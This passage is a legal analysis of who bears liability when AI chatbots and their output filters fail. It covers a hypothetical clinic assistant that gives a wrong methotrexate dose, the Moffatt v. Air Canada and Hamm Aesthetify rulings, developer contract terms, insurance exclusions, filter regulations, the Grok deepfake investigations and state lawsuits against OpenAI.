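American states differ, and some combine the two rules. In California negligence cases, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each owes only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court held that this limit does not apply to companies that are strictly liable for selling the same defective product. A patient therefore has another reason to argue that a chatbot is a product.

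A company that pays more than its share can usually recover the excess from the others through a claim for contribution. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), California's Supreme Court allowed defendants to divide a loss according to fault.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. It can move the whole cost from one company to another, whoever was to blame. It does not bind the victim, and it is worth nothing if the company that gave it has no money.

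### When a supplier makes only a part

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the supplier of a component is liable if the component is itself defective, or if the supplier substantially took part in building it into the finished product and the combination was defective. A valve maker is therefore not liable merely because somebody fits its sound valve to a badly designed boiler.

This rule could protect a filter supplier if the clinic raised the threshold to 0.8. The supplier can argue that its component worked, because it would have blocked the wrong methotrexate dose at the default setting. That argument fails if the supplier's own engineers recommended 0.8 for clinics, and it is much weaker if the fatal dose scored only 0.1.

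A developer might also argue in its defence that its model is a component of the clinic's assistant. This would be reasonable if the clinic had uploaded a leaflet with the wrong dose and the model had repeated it. If the model invented the dose, the patient can argue that the component itself was defective.

The EU's new product liability directive makes the manufacturer of the finished product and the manufacturer of a defective component, which can be software, jointly and severally liable. A company that has a product made and presents it as its own also counts as a manufacturer, which might include a clinic that puts its name on an assistant. The component manufacturer is not liable if the defect came from the design of the whole product or from instructions given by the finished product's manufacturer.

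The directive mostly leaves contribution between liable parties to national law, with one exception for small software companies. It lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agree by contract not to seek contribution from that company. An injured patient could still sue the small company.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim a bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and then applied for a refund.

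The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, which was the difference between what he had paid and what the discounted flights would have cost, plus interest and fees.

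Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked and relied on contract terms without producing them, so a company with stronger evidence might do better. The decision comes from a small claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

### The Hamm ruling on the Aesthetify chatbot

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm had much more information when it decided a similar question on 12 May 2026. The defendant was Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors are two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the company's chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes. The chatbot later called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments". Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist.

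Aesthetify said that a contractor, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot. It said the training used only its own website texts and answers to common questions, and that none of these contained the false claim. It also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously.

The court held that the answers were Aesthetify's own commercial conduct, because the company had put the chatbot into operation and had enough influence over it. Aesthetify proved that influence when it stopped the false claims after the association complained. It had an instruction added to make the chatbot answer neutrally when a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and an output filter installed that removed the word from answers.

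Aesthetify's repair therefore became evidence against the company. An American court could use a later filter in the same way, since Rule 407 allows such evidence to prove control when the parties dispute it. The repair was also crude, because Aesthetify had employed some real specialists and the filter would suppress true answers about them too.

Aesthetify argued that it could not have foreseen the error. The court replied that patients obviously ask about doctors' qualifications, that healthcare calls for especially strict standards, and that the company could reasonably have been expected to make the change before the launch, since it was so easy to make afterwards. The court also rejected the argument that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. It thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify was unlikely to have installed a chatbot that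 its customers distrusted. The court left open whether the result would change if a user provoked the false answer with a leading question.

Aesthetify must pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter and faces fines of up to €250,000 if it repeats the claims. The judgment is against the company, not the two doctors personally, and awards no damages.

The ruling was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the Federal Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on an appeal by December 2026.

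### Why neither ruling settles what the developer owes

No developer or contractor was a party to either case, so neither court had to decide how to divide liability. The legal grounds also fit deployers better than developers. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because he was its customer. The Hamm court applied a law against misleading commercial practices, under which a business answers for the contractors it uses. A developer that never dealt with the customer and had nothing to sell in the clinic would be a much less obvious defendant under either rule.

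DLA Piper concludes from the two cases that a deployer may be unable to argue that a developer or vendor is solely responsible for what a chatbot tells consumers. The developer could still be partly responsible. Aesthetify could try to recover its costs from Curia, and Air Canada from whoever supplied its chatbot, although such small sums would hardly justify a lawsuit. A patient in intensive care has a much larger claim and could sue the developer directly for a defective design or for negligence.

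### What developers' contracts say

The second step often depends on the contract between the developer and the deployer. OpenAI and Microsoft both put much of the responsibility for a customised system on the customer.

Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts. In OpenAI's version for US government buyers (2026), this includes activity by people who reach the service through the customer's own application. A clinic with similar terms would be responsible to OpenAI for what its patients do with the assistant.

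OpenAI's 2025 services agreement forbids customers from bypassing its "protective measures or safety mitigations". But a clinic that never calls OpenAI's optional moderation service arguably hasn't bypassed any of these, even though its answers go out without that check.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Its terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, in the same document, tell customers to verify the product's information and use their own professional judgment. If the clinic sought contribution, OpenAI could point to these clauses. The patient would answer that nobody showed patients the clauses, and that a company selling a healthcare product can foresee medical use.

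The contract also limits what a customer can recover. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an archive copy from August 2026, quotes a clause under which neither side is liable to the other for indirect or consequential damages. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes another in which OpenAI disclaims responsibility for customer content. If a clinic paid a patient and then sued OpenAI for a share, the parties would probably argue over whether that payment was a consequential loss. The damages clause would not limit the patient's claim, because the patient never agreed to it.

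Both companies offer indemnities for their models' outputs, but only against intellectual property claims. Under its service terms, OpenAI withdraws the protection if the customer or the customer's users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant filtering or safety feature. A deployer could therefore lose its indemnity because of something a user did. Beta services have no indemnity.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* is more specific about who must configure what. For most services that generate text on Azure, the customer must:

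- include an instruction telling the model not to infringe copyright
- test the system for copied material, deal with any significant copying and keep a report
- keep the filter for protected text switched on and set to block
- keep the filter for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around the model's safeguards, switched on and set to block.

A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must show that it met all of Microsoft's conditions. If it chose the faster mode that checks text after displaying it, Microsoft does not cover anything the filter flags too late. Microsoft does not impose these conditions on products whose safety systems are fixed, such as its Copilots. This divides the risk sensibly, because customers have to prove their settings only where they can change them.

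None of these promises would help in the methotrexate case. They give a clinic that keeps every filter on some protection if its assistant copies a poem, but none if the assistant's advice leads to a patient being poisoned or its output falsely accuses one of the doctors of a crime. The filter settings would still matter as evidence of whether the clinic took reasonable care.

### Who pays when the clinic loosened the threshold

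Now suppose a separate company supplied the clinic's filter. The wrong dose gets through because of the clinic's higher threshold, and a jury sets damages at $1 million for the patient, who did nothing wrong. The jury assigns 50% of the fault to the clinic for raising the threshold without testing what would get through, 30% to the developer because its model wrote the answer, and 20% to the filter supplier because its settings menu gave no warning about medical advice.

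If all three can pay, their final shares are $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000. The table shows what happens if the filter supplier is insolvent and pays nothing. The California row is based on an award of $600,000 for economic losses and $400,000 for pain and suffering.

| Rule, with the filter supplier insolvent | Clinic pays | Developer pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
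| California's rule for negligence | $575,000 | $345,000 | $920,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $625,000 | $375,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability, and the clinic indemnifies the developer | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the clinic and the developer have to cover the supplier's $200,000. The table divides it five to three, in line with their shares of the fault. A California appeals court adopted this approach in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlosser* (1983). Without such a rule, the company that paid the patient first could have to cover the supplier's whole share. If the clinic paid first, it would pay $1 million, recover $300,000 from the developer and lose $700,000.

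In California, the patient loses only $80,000, the supplier's 20% share of the compensation for pain and suffering. The other two companies cover the supplier's $120,000 share of the economic losses.

The last row assumes that the clinic promised to cover any claim arising from its own changes to the filter. The patient receives the same amount, but the clinic now bears the developer's share as well as the supplier's. Courts often read such promises narrowly when they would protect a company from its own carelessness, so the developer would need clear wording. The promise also protects the developer only to the extent that the clinic can pay. If the clinic had only $400,000, the developer would have to pay the patient the other $600,000 and could recover none of it.

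The developer could also indemnify the clinic. Suppose it had promised to cover injury claims as long as the clinic kept the default threshold, much as OpenAI and Microsoft now do for copyright claims. The clinic would have lost that protection when it moved the slider, and would have to pay its own $500,000.

The filter supplier might persuade the jury that its component worked and that it was not at fault. If the jury kept the clinic's and developer's shares in the same proportion, the clinic would pay $625,000 and the developer $375,000. They would pay the same amounts under joint and several liability if the supplier were at fault but insolvent.

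### How control changes the shares

If the developer hosted the model with a filter that no customer could change, a jury might put only 10% of the fault on the clinic, for using a general assistant to answer questions about medicines. In a state with full joint and several liability, the patient could still collect the entire $1 million from the clinic, which would then have to recover $900,000 from the others. Control over the filter therefore affects how the defendants split the loss much more than it affects the patient's right to be paid.

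The clinic still has some control when the filter is fixed. Aesthetify influenced its chatbot through a written instruction as well as a filter, and any deployer can take an assistant off its website.

The supplier of an adjustable filter has a good argument for a smaller share of liability if it warns customers what each setting lets through, but a weaker one if it has to approve changes to the settings. If Microsoft approved a clinic's request to switch the filters off, for example, it would struggle to argue that it did not expect unfiltered medical answers.

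The clinic might instead download an open-weight model, remove the filter that came with it and run the model on its own computers. The developer would see no scores, could not correct the error and might not know the clinic existed, so the clinic would probably bear most of the loss.

American courts have long dealt with a similar problem in cases about machines whose owners removed the safety guards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured a hand in a plastic-moulding machine after the employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a substantial change made after the sale. Two later decisions by the same court narrowed this protection. *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because the manufacturer might have deliberately designed it for use without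 the guard. *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder, held that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard even if the design was safe.

A downloadable model is more like the forklift than the moulding machine, because it runs without its filter and the developer knows that many people will leave the filter out. Some have good reasons to do so, such as research or a task with no contact with the public, so not every open-weight model is defective. But a developer that recommends its model for medical use without mentioning the filter could deserve a substantial share of the liability.

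Contract terms sometimes forbid removing the filter. OpenAI's terms bar customers from modifying software they download from it, unless an open-source licence gives them that right. A breach would help OpenAI in a dispute with the clinic, but the terms would not bind the patient.

In the EU, the directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software would protect some developers. A company that builds an exempt model into a commercial product is liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the product. Removing a filter could also count as a substantial modification, which would make the clinic the manufacturer of the modified system. The patient might then be able to sue only the clinic under the directive.

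### Insurers are excluding generative AI

All these calculations assume that someone can pay, and for a small deployer that is usually an insurer. Commercial general liability policies cover businesses against claims for injuries, property damage and certain other wrongs, including defamation. Until recently, most did not mention AI, so they could cover AI losses by default.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to injury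 and damage from a business's products or completed work.

Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April to use ISO's generative AI exclusion forms or their own equivalents. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that by the end of July a nationwide review had found 4,078 filings of such exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, and covers filings with state regulators, so it does not show how many businesses have lost cover. In July an executive who helped write the standard forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

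Insurers have good reason to worry about a single error that leads to many claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that approves an entire production run, resulting in thousands of identical claims. Similarly, if a thousand clinics use a filter that misses weekly medicines, all of them could injure patients in the same month.

The exclusions apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI, and lawyers will argue about how far that phrase reaches. If a nurse copies a dose from the assistant into a patient's chart, any resulting injury arises from both the AI and the nurse's failure to check the dose. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", quotes the standard definition, which covers trained systems that can create "content or responses". A classifier that only produces a score may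 fall outside that definition, but an insurer could still argue that a filter supplier's losses arise from the model whose text the classifier checks. No leading court decision has interpreted the exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

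CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 affect the doctor falsely accused of stealing opioids more directly than the patient, because both remove general liability cover for defamation. The patient's claim would more likely fall under the clinic's malpractice policy, since general liability policies often exclude professional medical services. But AI exclusions are also spreading to professional cover. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover professional errors, and it extends to a policyholder's failure to spot AI content from someone else.

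Businesses cannot easily replace the lost cover. Rosanes reports that no state-licensed insurer offered a standard product to fill the gap, whereas separate cyber policies were already on sale when insurers excluded cyber risks. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that cyber and technology policies may still cover some AI losses, such as privacy claims, but a methotrexate overdose is a very different loss. Some insurers may cover AI for a higher premium, because customers who use it throughout their business will not want a policy that excludes it.

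An exclusion reduces what the patient can collect from the clinic, but not what the clinic owes. Suppose the clinic owes $500,000 of the $1 million, its insurer refuses to pay, and it has $200,000 of its own. Under several liability, the patient receives only $700,000, even though the developer and the filter supplier pay their shares in full. Under joint and several liability, those two companies must cover the missing $300,000. As more deployers lose their insurance, victims have more reason to sue the developer, even when the deployer was mostly to blame.

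## What legislators and regulators require of filters

In a negligence case, a court decides after the injury what a careful company would have done. Some legislators have written part of the answer down in advance, and regulators can enforce it before anyone gets hurt. The rules that affect output filters are of four kinds:

- a duty to prevent certain listed outputs, such as content that encourages suicide
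- a duty to remove material after someone reports it
- a duty to assess risks and reduce them
- a ban on misleading claims, including claims about safety.

The table gives the main examples as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duty | Who can enforce it | Penalty or award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content | Anyone whom a violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
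| Washington HB 2225 (from January 2027) | Operators of companion chatbots | Have a plan to detect and respond to self-harm | Users and the state | Actual damages, which a court may triple |
| EU AI Act, ban on sexual deepfakes | Providers and users of AI systems | Have adequate safeguards against such images | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
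| China's 2023 measures | Providers of generative AI to the public | Prevent listed content, and delete it when found | Regulators | Warnings, suspension and penalties under other laws |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms that mainly host users' content | Remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | Federal Trade Commission | More than $50,000 per violation |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission, and users who suffer a loss | 6% of worldwide turnover |
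| UK Online Safety Act | Services for sharing content, search services and pornography sites | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Ofcom, the UK regulator | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Florida's deceptive practices act | Businesses that sell to consumers | Make no misleading claims | The state, and consumers who lose money | $10,000 per wilful violation |

### Suicide and self-harm content

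The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. For users it knows are minors, the operator must also take reasonable measures against sexual images and remind them every three hours to take a break. These duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight*.

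The law requires operators to have a protocol but does not require their filters to be perfect. An operator whose filter misses one dangerous reply could argue that it complied because it had a protocol. The user's lawyer would answer that a protocol that regularly fails is not one "for preventing" such content. The statute sets no error rate that would settle the argument.

It also leaves "violation" undefined, so the total at $1,000 per violation could vary widely. If someone had 300 conversations with a chatbot that had no protocol, the claim might be worth $300,000 if a court counts each conversation as a violation, or $1,000 if it counts the missing protocol as a single violation.

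From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but they don't have to report how many harmful replies reached users. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress, detection has improved or the filter has become oversensitive, and readers won't be able to tell which from the published number.

Washington's governor signed a similar law, HB 2225, on 24 March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The required plan must also cover eating disorders, PolicyRisk's *Washington HB 2225* reports. Unlike California's law, Washington's sets no fixed sum per violation and instead treats violations as breaches of the state's Consumer Protection Act, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains.

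That choice limits what a bereaved family can recover. In *Ambach v. French* (2009), Washington's Supreme Court held that private claims under the Consumer Protection Act cover injury to business or property, but not personal injury. Parents might therefore recover a subscription fee under the act, but they would need a negligence or product liability claim to recover damages for their child's death.

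Both laws can cover apps that don't call themselves companions. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that definitions of this kind are often broad and that people use general services such as ChatGPT in similar ways. But both laws exclude many business tools. California's exempts bots used only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover the assistant in the clinic example, and a wrong methotrexate dose is not self-harm content in any case.

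### The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes

In July 2026 the EU added two bans to its AI Act, one on systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The text, which the Council of the EU (2026) published, says more about safeguards than any of the American statutes. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, breaks the ban in either of two situations:

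- The system's purpose is to make such material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical modification, and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The preamble lists filtering among the possible safeguards, along with refusal training, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider must also account for foreseeable circumvention. A filter that fails when a user writes "transparent swimsuit" instead of "naked" would therefore probably be inadequate. But if a user had to retrain the model to get the image, the provider would have a much better defence.

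The rule is far more lenient for businesses that merely use an AI system, which break the ban only if they use the system in order to make the forbidden material. If a wedding photographer edits pictures with a tool that has no output filter and one accidentally comes out indecent, the photographer has not broken the ban, though the tool's provider may have. A company that sells an app under its own name would usually count as a provider, even if another company built the model.

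Violating the new bans carries the AI Act's highest tier of fines, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in November that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. These national gaps matter most for small apps. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the EU's own AI Office has exclusive authority over systems made by the same company or group as their model, and over systems that are part of a very large platform.

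### China's numerical targets

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. They hold the provider responsible as the producer of the content. Providers must prevent many kinds of output, including incitement to overthrow the state, terrorism, obscenity and harmful false information. If they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, delete it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

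In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that set numerical requirements for these duties. It called for a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and two sets of test questions. The system had to refuse at least 95% of the questions in the set it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those in the set of sensitive but legitimate questions. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

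The second target limits overblocking, which most safety laws do not address. Both targets apply to the whole system, including the model's trained refusals. They are less demanding than they look. A system that exactly met both on the million outputs used earlier, of which 1,000 were harmful, would let 50 harmful outputs through and block 49,950 harmless ones. The list of questions to refuse includes political speech that most democracies protect, so a high score does not mean that the system protects its users from injury.

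### The Ultraman cases

Two Chinese copyright cases show what courts there expect a filter to achieve. In both, the Chinese licensee of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, sued companies offering AI image generators.

In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against the operator of a website that generated pictures through another company's model. When a user asked for Ultraman, the site produced recognisable copies or variations of the character. The court held that the operator had infringed the Ultraman licensee's rights to reproduce and adapt the work. It also found that the operator had not taken reasonable care, because the site had no complaints channel, did not warn users against infringement and did not label its images as AI-generated. The licensee asked for 300,000 yuan, and the court awarded 10,000, about $1,400.

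The site began blocking keywords during the case, but a user who typed "Tiga", the name of one Ultraman character, could still get an infringing picture. The court ordered the site to improve its filtering until ordinary prompts about Ultraman no longer produced images substantially similar to the originals.

That order requires a result, rather than the blocking of particular words. A list of every character's name could still miss a prompt such as "a silver and red giant with a glowing light on its chest". Comparing the finished picture with the originals would catch more. The order covers only ordinary prompts, so the site did not have to stop every user determined to get around the filter. The court also declined to order the removal of Ultraman pictures from the training data, because the site had not trained the model.

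The second case involved a platform in Hangzhou where users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained small add-on models on them and shared the results. In September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform had contributed to its users' infringement, though it had not itself copied the character. The court noted that Ultraman was famous, and that the platform displayed the add-ons prominently, made money from the service and had not taken reasonable precautions. The platform had to pay 30,000 yuan. An appeals court upheld the ruling in December 2024.

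Famous characters are unusually easy to filter because they have names and fixed appearances. The cases about them are therefore better guidance for a developer whose filter can work from a list, such as one of medicines taken weekly like methotrexate, than for one whose filter has to recognise a user's growing delusion.

### Removing material after a report

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Only the Federal Trade Commission can enforce the removal duty, so victims cannot sue a platform under the act for ignoring a request.

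A filter that finds identical copies by matching files does not catch new images. If a user asks a chatbot to show the same woman in a different pose, she has to find and report that image too. The act also applies mainly to platforms where users share content, so an app that shows each picture only to the person who requested it may not have to accept removal requests.

Notice rules suit stored content better than generated content. A platform can delete a false post about the clinic's doctor, but deleting one of the assistant's answers does not stop the model from repeating the accusation to the next patient. To comply in any useful sense, the clinic would have to prevent that, perhaps by filtering the doctor's name, as Aesthetify did with the German word for a specialist. Such a blunt filter would also block answers about the doctor's opening hours.

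### Assessing and reducing risk

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and threats to children, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they identify. The DSA does not explicitly require output filters, but a company that identified a risk and had an effective filter available would need a good reason not to use it.

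The UK's Online Safety Act is broadly similar. Its duties on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, and its duties on content harmful to children followed in July. RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns* notes that Ofcom can also ask a court to disrupt a company's business.

The weakness of this approach is that the company writes the first assessment of its own risks. If it leaves something out, nobody may notice until people get hurt.

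### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could post a photograph of a real person and tell Grok to undress that person. Grok is xAI's chatbot and is built into X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

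Regulators and the company then reacted in this order:

- On 5 January 2026 Ofcom contacted X, and on 12 January it opened a formal investigation.
- By 15 January X had told the regulator that it had added measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, according to Ofcom (2026).
- On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation.
- On 3 February the UK's data protection regulator began to investigate both X and xAI.
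- In February and March Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok from their own accounts.
- In June a new investigation found that Grok still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women (IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026)).
- On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints, as Digital Policy Alert (2026) records.

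X announced its new measures within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, which is good evidence that some restrictions had been feasible earlier, although the June report suggests that the new measures were incomplete. Vergnolle argues that the earlier lack of safeguards was a choice. Internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, while the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

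X had published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concluded that Grok was either part of X or a related system, and that X should therefore have assessed it. The Commission has not yet said whether it agrees, and its investigation was still open on 3 December.

British law treated the same model, Grok, differently on X and in its separate app. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts with one user at a time, does not search the web and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom could investigate images that Grok posted on X, where other users saw them. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the app, only whether the app kept children away from pornography. An image may humiliate its victim just as much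 in either case, and the same filter could have blocked it in both.

In the UK, creating or requesting such an image of an adult without consent became a crime on 6 February. The offence applies to the app's user but not to the company's filter. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the AI Act's new ban when it could have enforced the DSA more vigorously. This argument is persuasive for Grok on X, where the DSA already applied, but less so for an image generator outside any very large platform. The DSA's risk duties may not cover such a generator, whereas the ban applies to the provider wherever the image appears.

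Private lawsuits are also continuing, including the one by three Tennessee teenagers. Plaintiffs accuse xAI of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails" and of training its model on abuse material. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission has announced a final decision on the Grok images. The episode has so far led to tighter safeguards and new legislation, but apparently no ruling on who owes the victims compensation.

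### How a promise of safety can create liability

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The part of the case that differs most from the private lawsuits rests on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

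Florida's *Complaint* cites a test under which a statement or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave that person worse off. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that ChatGPT was safe while knowing it often gave false or dangerous information, and that OpenAI claimed to test its products adequately while cutting safety work short for profit. The complaint reproduces advertising aimed at parents and objects that some other OpenAI advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

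This kind of legal claim concerns the advertisement, so the state can win without tracing an injury to any particular output. Suppose the company that supplies the clinic's filter advertises that it "blocks 99% of dangerous medical advice", but its own tests show 80%. The state would have to prove that the company made the statement, that it was false, and that it was likely to mislead a reasonable buyer into, for example, paying for a weaker product than advertised. The company could be liable even if the filter had, by luck, caught every dangerous answer so far.

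Several defences from injury cases are also ineffective here. A patient who lied to the assistant might recover less, but the lie has no bearing on whether the 99% figure is true. It also doesn't matter whether the patient would have taken the tablets anyway.

The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. If 3,000 clinics in the state bought the filter because of the advertisement, the maximum could be $30 million with each purchase counted as a violation, or $10,000 with the whole campaign counted as one.

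Penalties go to the state, however, and the act does not apply to claims for personal injury or death. Florida's negligence and strict liability counts differ because they would require the state to connect ChatGPT to actual harm.

The complaint also relies on the act's separate ban on unfair practices. Under the test it cites, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. This resembles the risk-utility test for a defective design, except that the state can point to harm to consumers in general. An unfairness claim would need much more evidence of harm than a claim about a false advertisement.

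### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The same outside lawyers helped bring the suits, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and easily bypassed guardrails. Some suits add other claims, such as Montana's under its privacy law and Iowa's over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

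The states have reason to think this approach works. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Meta agreed in August to settle with nearly every state over children's safety for $18 billion. Because Meta settled, the result does not show how a court would judge a chatbot company's promises. Counting Florida's case, nine state courts will now consider similar claims, and they could disagree.

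*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". OpenAI also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity, and that it wants rules for the whole industry instead of one company.

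The point about imperfection is a good answer to the claim that each harmful output proves wrongdoing, but a weaker answer to a charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told parents before they let their children use the product. If the advertisements and warnings conflicted, a court would have to decide what a reasonable parent would have understood from both. The averages don't help much either, because a product can be harmless to most teenagers and still be less safe than advertised. "Industry-leading" is also a safety claim that the states could ask OpenAI to support.

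OpenAI's best defence may be that many of the statements are too vague to be false. American courts usually excuse "puffery", general praise that no sensible buyer treats as a fact. Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which would be hard to disprove because it expresses an aim. A specific promise that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default is easier to test, and a published figure for the share of harmful content a filter catches is the easiest to test.

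This gives companies a reason to replace specific promises with vague ones, which would leave parents and deployers less informed. A company can avoid most of the risk by publishing its test results along with their limits, as OpenAI often does in its system cards. The risk arises when the marketing department turns "98.7% on difficult test cases" into "safe for your family".

### Whether compliance protects a company

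Meeting a legal requirement usually helps a defendant but does not rule out liability. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be driving carelessly, because the limit sets a minimum standard of care for ordinary conditions. American courts generally treat safety statutes the same way, so a jury can consider compliance as evidence of reasonable care and still decide that the company should have done more.

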